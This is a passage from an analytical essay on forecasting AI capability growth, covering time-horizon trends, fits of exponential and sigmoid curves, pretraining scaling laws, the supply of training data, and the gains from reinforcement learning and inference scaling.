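The simplified version also conflicts with METR's doubling times. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add. A sigmoid's percentage growth rate, r(1 − h/K), falls as h rises towards the ceiling K, so the growth rate of a product of sigmoids falls too. Its doubling time should therefore lengthen, but the doubling time METR measured has shortened. The full model can fit a speed-up because its reasoning term is zero until reasoning models appear.

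The June 2026 inflection is a weaker result than the November 2024 one because it falls more than six months after the last model in the data. The predicted slowdown follows from the assumed shape of the curve, since the data include no measurements of it. Ge and colleagues report that their model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 3, 2026.

Both projections soon proved too low. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon had doubled every 196 days, leading models would have reached about 6.4 hours by early July. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was already nearly twice that in February. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially after June. Results on tasks that a program can check give no sign yet that the reasoning part has passed its inflection.

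The separation of base models from reasoning is the part of the model worth keeping. As with the engines behind the airspeed records, the next technology may not arrive in time. Ge and colleagues say their predicted plateau depends on there being no more significant breakthroughs, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely those are.

This condition makes the model hard to test. If growth continues, a defender of the model can attribute it to a new breakthrough, and almost any large improvement in training could count as one. A fair test would require defining in advance what counts as a new component.

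### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a stricter method. Flexible curves tend to match the data used to fit them, so Epoch tested each curve on later models. It fitted the curve to all models released before a cut-off date, predicted the scores of later ones, and recorded the errors. Then it added one more observation to the fitting set and repeated the process. For METR's data, the first cut-off was in January 2024. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each cut-off.

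It ran this test on four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

The first of the eight curves was a straight line, which on the second measure means exponential growth in hours. The second used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, and the third was a line whose slope could change once. The other five all accelerated, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a specific date.

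On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The main conclusions held when Epoch changed how it selected the models, for example by counting only the major numbered releases of three companies. But several of the accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

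WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. The result may also reflect a lack of data, since the scores cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

If Epoch's explanation is right, the acceleration is specific to certain kinds of work. The three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that other work may not have seen the same gains.

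Epoch tested eight curves, but none was a sigmoid, and it did not allow the quadratic, for instance, to bend downwards. Only the separate lines for reasoning and other models, and the line with a change of slope, could have shown a slowdown. The results are therefore good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but little evidence on whether it will reach a ceiling. Epoch's best curve separates reasoning models from other models, as Ge and colleagues' second model does. Epoch's has reasoning models continuing along a line, while Ge and colleagues' has them flattening, and Epoch didn't test which fits better.

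A second speed-up in 2026 is harder to establish from public models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) found that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's capability index, but outside estimates on Epoch's index put it on the existing trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

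METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, based on data that included models the company had not released. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that, with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress.

### How much the early curve reveals

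Both sides of this argument accept that exponential growth eventually ends, but they disagree about what to forecast when it shows no sign of stopping.

If horizons follow a sigmoid, the slowdown is hard to detect until late in the approach to the inflection. Suppose that horizons initially double every 131 days and eventually level off at a ceiling. When they reach a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by a tenth and the doubling time has risen to 146 days. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so its data could not reveal the change, even though the inflection would be only about 14 months away. At a third of the ceiling, the doubling time is about 197 days, which would be easier to notice, but the inflection is then only four months away.

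METR gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. With only the left side of the curve, small differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. METR adds that it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. These reasons justify using an exponential to describe past growth, but they are weaker support for extending it far into the future, because data that can't locate the ceiling can't show that it is far away.

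Moss put numbers on this uncertainty by fitting four kinds of growth to the task results in METR's January 2026 data. The curves describe ability on a logarithmic scale, so the linear one means exponential growth in the time horizon. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts for the 50% horizon were very different:

| Growth in ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
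|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss cautions that the 95% ranges are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exactly known. The wider problem is that any single row appears to give a forecast accurate to within a few years, while the choice between rows depends mostly on prior belief. The last row supports Ge and colleagues' modest claim better than their own sigmoid does, because Moss fitted its curve to all the task results and it matched them about as well as the exponential did.

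Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data had almost no effect on the estimate of that date. When Moss added METR's older models, the trend had a kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. This agrees with Epoch's finding that reasoning models began a separate trend.

Astral Codex Ten argues that people tend to expect trends to level off too soon. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. The blog puts Ge and colleagues' paper first in its list of mistaken sigmoids. These examples show that a forecaster's sense that a trend must soon slow is poor evidence that it will. They don't show how often such forecasts fail, because the blog chose them for having failed. One could also easily list people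 who extended trends too far.

For cases where nobody understands what drives a trend, the blog recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its usual form, a trend that has lasted T years has this chance of surviving another t years:

T / (T + t)

The blog's rule gives AI's growth a 22% chance of ending within two years if the trend is counted from 2019. The faster growth since early 2024 is not quite three years old, so the same rule gives it about a 40% chance of ending within two years. Growth could then return to the older, slower rate rather than plateau.

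Lindy's law is also meant for cases of complete ignorance, and people know a good deal about what goes into AI progress. According to the blog, forecasts based on things like data-centre construction and better algorithms are preferable, and anyone who predicts a plateau should explain what will cause it or say why Lindy's law should not be the default. It seems fair to ask the same of anyone who projects the exponential ten years ahead.

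Over the past year, forecasts that extended the exponential have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40, to allow for a recent speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an attack on predicting AI progress by drawing straight lines on graphs, now carries a note from its author that reads "It looks like I was wrong!"

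Being right for a year does not establish that a trend will last, so the better arguments concern the mechanism. One comes from work by Sinha and colleagues that Ge and colleagues cite in their own paper. If a task consists of many steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model with accuracy p on each step has an even chance of completing n steps, where

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy on each step, the formula gives 69 steps, and at 99.9% it gives 693. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the task ten times as long, so accuracy on each step can flatten towards 100% while the time horizon continues to grow exponentially. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

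Some people expect growth in time horizons to accelerate. Todd reports their argument that a model which has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A commenter on Todd's article objected that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can finish a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to guide a large project for years. If long projects need additional skills, each further doubling could be as hard as the last, or harder.

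*METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizons will start growing more slowly in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company can quickly multiply spending that starts as a small part of its budget, but once that part is large, it can grow little faster than the budget as a whole. The slowdown would not mean that horizons had reached a ceiling.

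## Whether pretraining scaling laws still predict progress

A curve fitted to time horizons describes past progress without including its causes. Scaling laws include causes, so a developer who knows next year's budget can estimate next year's loss. Estimating what the model will be able to do at that loss is much harder.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues published the first widely used laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss followed a power law, so each time computing power grew by a given factor, loss fell by the same fraction. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The fits implied that a developer with more computing power should use most of it to train a bigger model and only a little to train on more text.

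Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms, which make up the reducible loss, shrink as the model and its training text grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because α and β are similar, the model and the text should grow in roughly equal proportion. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat an older model four times its size that was trained with about the same computing power on much less text.

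Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so ten times the weights and ten times the tokens require 100 times the computing power. For Chinchilla and a model scaled up in this way, the formula gives

70 billion weights: L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.9367

700 billion weights: L = 1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 = 1.8138

The reducible loss halves, from 0.247 to 0.124. The total loss falls by only 6%, and perplexity from about 6.9 to 6.1.

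In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the published charts and found that the formula fitted poorly and that its error margins were implausibly narrow. With their corrected values, the irreducible loss is 1.82 and the same hundredfold increase cuts the reducible loss by 56%. The correction did not change the practical advice of about 20 tokens per weight.

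OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known successful forecast. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the law accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But on one reasoning test, where earlier models had done worse as they got larger, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

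The success with GPT-4 does not show how far such a law extends. Empirical Health's *LLM-style scaling laws hold for sensor data* describes a Google model of wearable-device readings that followed a similar power law. The model's gains flattened at around 10 million hours of data and 100 million weights, far below the scale at which language models were still improving.

### From loss to abilities

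In OpenAI's account of its models' losses, Pachocki matches the losses, after the fact, with the abilities that appeared. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 produced groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to arrive between 0.70 and 0.68, but nobody knows what they will be.

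Progress is hard to predict from loss partly because loss is an average over every token. A model that learns to add correctly improves its predictions for a few digits in a very large body of text, which barely changes the average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that while average loss falls smoothly, some tasks improve steadily, some level off and some get worse.

A study by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere suggests why some skills appear only in larger models. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, the researchers added rare examples of two artificial tasks, comparing numbers and modular addition, to the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. A small model learned a little from each rare example, but the next training steps on common material overwrote the change. A large model mastered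 the common material, which then changed the weights less, so the rare skill could accumulate. The total loss could fall smoothly throughout, even though the skill appeared only above a certain model size.

Attempts to forecast benchmark scores have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed the existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which includes work done at Apple, reports better results. Its method predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, without predicting loss first, and works well on several popular benchmarks.

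These findings are compatible if forecasts hold within one training method but fail across methods. That would also explain why OpenAI could forecast GPT-4 from its own smaller runs. Better forecasting tools may also help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* presents a method that does not assume every task follows the same kind of curve, and it predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than the usual logistic formula.

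All of these forecasts leave out the gains from later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that models trained specifically for the test tasks can make performance look more predictable than it is.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures Kaplan published in December, gives o3 a higher capability score than GPT-4.5 (149 versus 137), even though o3 also had a higher loss (0.902 versus 0.876). Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

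Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much reasoning models with downloadable weights have improved without a fall in pretraining loss. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, about half of the progress would have happened without any fall in loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models.

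### How a power law becomes exponential growth

A power law has diminishing returns, since every halving of the reducible loss costs another hundredfold increase in computing power. It can still produce steady progress over time if computing power grows exponentially. Let R be the reducible loss and C the computing power, with R proportional to C^(−b). If C grows by a factor g every year, then after t years

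R = R₀ · g^(−bt)

This is exponential decay, so the reducible loss halves at regular intervals. Halving for every hundredfold increase gives b = ln 2 / ln 100, or about 0.15. If each halving brings a similar gain on an ability index, the index rises in a straight line and time horizons grow exponentially. That similar gain is an assumption about how ability relates to loss, and it does not follow from the scaling law.

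Researchers multiply computing power by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Efficiency triples when better methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with a third of the computing power. If computing power also grows fivefold in the same year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents to show how long the reducible loss would take to halve at various growth rates of effective compute.

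| Yearly growth in computing power | No efficiency gain | Efficiency 3× a year | Efficiency 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 2.5× | 5.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| None | never | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |

The top row shows the historical rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth.

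The middle row uses the rate at which the world is adding AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if the leading companies take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so their share can double only once or twice more. After that, they could still devote more of their computing power to a single run or train for longer, but these options are limited too.

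OpenAI, like Anthropic, has chosen to hold back. It said publicly in 2026 that it had temporarily slowed its scaling to meet safety standards, and its largest planned training run remained on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

### Whether efficiency can grow without more computing power

The table's columns matter more than its rows, but they are less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including training after pretraining, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author warns that published estimates for pretraining run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, partly because companies rarely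 disclose how much computing power they use.

Changes in model design seem too small to explain a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two designs are not so different.

Better training data could account for much of the gain. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, and they train small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power.

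Some methods also save a larger share of computation as training runs get larger. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ gives a factor of more than 20,000, though this extrapolates across more than five orders of magnitude. If the pattern is real, some of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of inventions comes from using one old invention at larger scales.

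Better data could keep raising efficiency even if computing power stopped growing. But if the efficiency gains depend on scale, they would slow along with computing power, and the bottom row of the table would be too optimistic.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker give a more pessimistic forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power, and derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. They calculate that if computing power grows only as fast as OpenAI has projected, models will reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

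Recent evidence from Anthropic seems to point the other way. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of earlier years, had found that computing power contributed more than algorithms.

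But a single training run accounts for only part of a company's spending on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data all use it (机器之心). Anthropic's record therefore shows that models can improve without ever-larger final training runs, but not that they would keep improving if the company's whole supply of chips stopped growing, which is the case Whitfill and colleagues model.

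### The reported wall of late 2024

By late 2024, the leading companies had gone about a year without releasing a much larger model that was dramatically better than its predecessor. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* collects news reports from that time. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

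The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the account of Claude 3.5 Opus. It said the model had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's output. This made commercial sense because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so a small model with most of a large one's ability was much easier to sell.

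OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, it had about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4, and OpenAI soon retired it.

OpenAI's published losses allow a rough check on whether GPT-4.5 fell short. Its loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. An internal OpenAI model reached 0.732 in November 2026, so the irreducible loss on this test text must be lower than that, and GPT-4's reducible loss must have been at least 0.178. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents imply that ten times the computing power should remove 29% of the reducible loss, or at least 0.052. GPT-4.5's improvement was about two-thirds of that minimum, which supports the reports of disappointment at OpenAI. However, the exponents come from a different kind of text, and thezvi relays a concern that OpenAI may not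 have corrected for a change after GPT-4 in how it splits text into tokens.

Even without a shortfall, scaling up pretraining had become a poor use of money. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the capability index. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI therefore chose to do more reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and that GPT-5 was the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor.

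OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed near its 2024 level for about three years and then fell quickly, a drop that would not have happened if pretraining had reached a ceiling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the same data as evidence from inside a leading company that pretraining never plateaued.

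The size of this acceleration is less certain than its direction. Thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. The text also comes from OpenAI's own code, so a company that trained its models on more code could lower this loss without improving them equally elsewhere.

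Anthropic's figures come from different test text and show a milder change. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude, in March 2023, to 0.250 for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model that November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year in the first period and 0.043 a year in the second, roughly twice as fast. Some of the drop may come from one large increase in model size. Todd infers from Mythos Preview's price, about five times that of earlier models, that it may be about five times as large.

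According to 机器之心, METR noted that OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index had not accelerated nearly as much as the fall in its models' loss. One likely reason is that OpenAI's earlier gains came almost entirely from training after pretraining. If pretraining then replaced it as the source of improvement in 2026, the loss would suddenly fall faster while overall progress changed much less.

The reports that pretraining had hit a wall were therefore partly right about one generation of models but wrong about pretraining in general. The recovery doesn't fully vindicate the scaling laws, because a scaling law describes one method at different sizes, and the companies say much of the improvement came from changing the method. Kaplan still uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the old laws cannot predict what loss a given computing budget will achieve several years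 ahead, because nobody knows how efficient the methods will be by then.

### How much text is left

At a conference in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, gave a more fundamental reason to expect progress from pretraining to stall. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet, and its text is finite, like fossil fuel.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula shows how much a shortage of text would matter. If Chinchilla's developers had had 100 times the computing power but no additional text, they could have trained a model 100 times as large on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The reducible loss would have fallen by 27%, compared with 50% if the model and the text had grown together. Even an infinitely large model would have cut it by only 34%, because the term for data would remain, so pretraining has a limit when the text and the method are fixed.

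The first version of *Will we run out of data?*, published in 2022 by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, predicted that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 revision estimated the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (90% confidence interval 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can reuse the same text. It projected that developers would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

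Losses fell faster in 2026 than before, so a shortage of training data had not yet stopped progress, partly because recent training runs were small relative to the supply. At 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated supply of 300 trillion, and most of 2026's Claude models used less computing power than that. Using the whole supply at the same ratio would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 50 times the largest known run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, they would have reached that size around the start of 2028.

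The supply could run out sooner, because developers often train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends to make it cheaper to run, and because no company has access to all public text. But the gains in efficiency reduce how much text a model needs for a given ability, and companies now spend heavily on improving their data. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

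Some of this effort goes into choosing the mixture of text. The experiments with rare tasks suggest that developers can teach a small model an uncommon skill by including more examples of it, which may cost less than training a larger model. Some effort also goes into generating text with models, as with Claude 3.5 Opus and Sonnet. The supply of such text isn't fixed, but developers still need a way to filter out bad examples.

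## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

From late 2024 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning and through writing out longer reasoning before they answered. Both take computing power, but a company pays for the training once and for the longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model. How long the gains can last depends partly on which of the two produced them.

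### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 reasoning model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program checks them, and the training software compares each answer's score with the group average.

Suppose that the right answer is 17, and the model's four attempts end in 12, 17, 20 and 71. The check gives the second attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The software then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

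advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73

each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

It adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct attempt more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. In a simplified case, the model could write only these four solutions, each with a 25% probability. Multiplying each probability by e^(0.1 × advantage), then rescaling so that they add up to 100%, would raise the correct solution's probability to 29.6% and lower each of the others to 23.5%. In real training, a rule called clipping limits how far one step can shift a token's probability.

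If all four attempts are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem half the time has an 88% chance of getting some of the four attempts right and some wrong. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, that chance is only 4%. Generating 16 attempts instead of four raises it to 15% but takes four times as much computation. The model therefore learns less from a fixed set of problems as it masters them.

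The reward also provides very little information. A solution thousands of tokens long receives a single number, which doesn't show which steps were good. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of computing power as next-token prediction does.

### Ceilings that belong to a recipe

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to find out whether the gains are predictable. They trained models on mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 others, and fitted a sigmoid to the results:

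R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that are correct after the run has used computing power C. R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. In their best recipe, B was about 2, which means a run makes 80% of its possible gain by 2M, 94% by 4M and 99% by 10M.

The formula predicted results well. In the longest run, which used 100,000 processor-hours on a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half.

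But some changes to the training recipe raised the ceiling. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. These improvements don't simply add up, though. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they reached it.

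The formula also applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, and no pass rate can exceed 100%. A developer who uses harder problems, a new kind of task or a better base model starts a new curve. A ceiling for one recipe is therefore no evidence of a ceiling for the whole field, although the experiments don't show that developers will always find a better recipe.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a better base model helps. It used chess as a small-scale test, training models on human play and then improving them with reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining consistently helped the models find a correct answer when they had many attempts.

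The choice of score also affects whether progress appears to level off. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents at Google DeepMind to play two video games and rated them with Elo scores, which are used to compare chess players and have no maximum. In one game, every tenfold increase in computing power added about 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that the stronger agent does better in about 80% of comparisons. The trend held for up to 100 times the computing power of the runs used to fit it, whereas the average game score did not extrapolate well. These agents were not language models, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law in every environment. Still, their result shows that a sigmoid in the pass rate can come from the scoring scale and need not mean that the learner has stopped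 improving.

It is unclear how far these findings apply outside mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the reliability of such forecasts varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

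### Longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning improves a model's answers at a given length and also teaches the model to make good use of much longer ones. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate these effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably its base model.

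| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the model's reasoning was up to 30 times as long, so it cost up to 30 times as much. The comparison covers only one pair of models, from the first generation of reasoning training, so the shares may be different now.

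McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how larger token allowances affect newer models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Raising the allowance from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though they used only 12 of them. Going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. A 600-fold increase added 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test. The gains on two software benchmarks were also small, but evaluators already gave models millions of tokens on those.

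Longer tasks need more tokens. For 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete it. When the human time doubled, the tokens needed rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. A fixed token allowance therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For leading models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the allowance 20-fold increased the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

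### Repeated attempts and teams of agents

Another way to spend more is to let a model try again. If it solves a problem with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 40% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and a 92% chance within 50. At a dollar per attempt, a correct answer costs $20 on average. But attempts are often far from independent. In METR's data, a model's runs on a task usually all succeeded or all failed.

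Someone or something also has to pick out the correct answer from the attempts. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, cites an earlier finding that the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic check, common ways of picking the best answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts. McFadyen and colleagues similarly found that repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam raised the share of questions answered correctly at least once by 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each submission was right, and by 9 points when it did not.

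A team of agents can divide a large job instead of repeating it. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Agents rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or the tests. Planning agents split up the work and worker agents carried it out. After four hours, the rebuilt versions passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models used, and every version eventually passed all of them.

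Adding agents did not help by itself. An older version of the system, running the same model as one of the new teams, made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours and produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents editing the same files. The new version had fewer than a thousand in four hours. Costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565 with little difference in quality, because a cheap model could do most of the work once an expensive one had planned it. These are a vendor's own results, and the task had unusually complete instructions, so most projects would probably be harder to divide.

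### The argument that faster growth was a one-off

Progress sped up in 2024, around the time companies began to train reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater spending on inference all arrived within a few months, so we can't tell from the timing which caused the speedup. Ord argues that spending on reinforcement learning and inference can't keep growing as it did.

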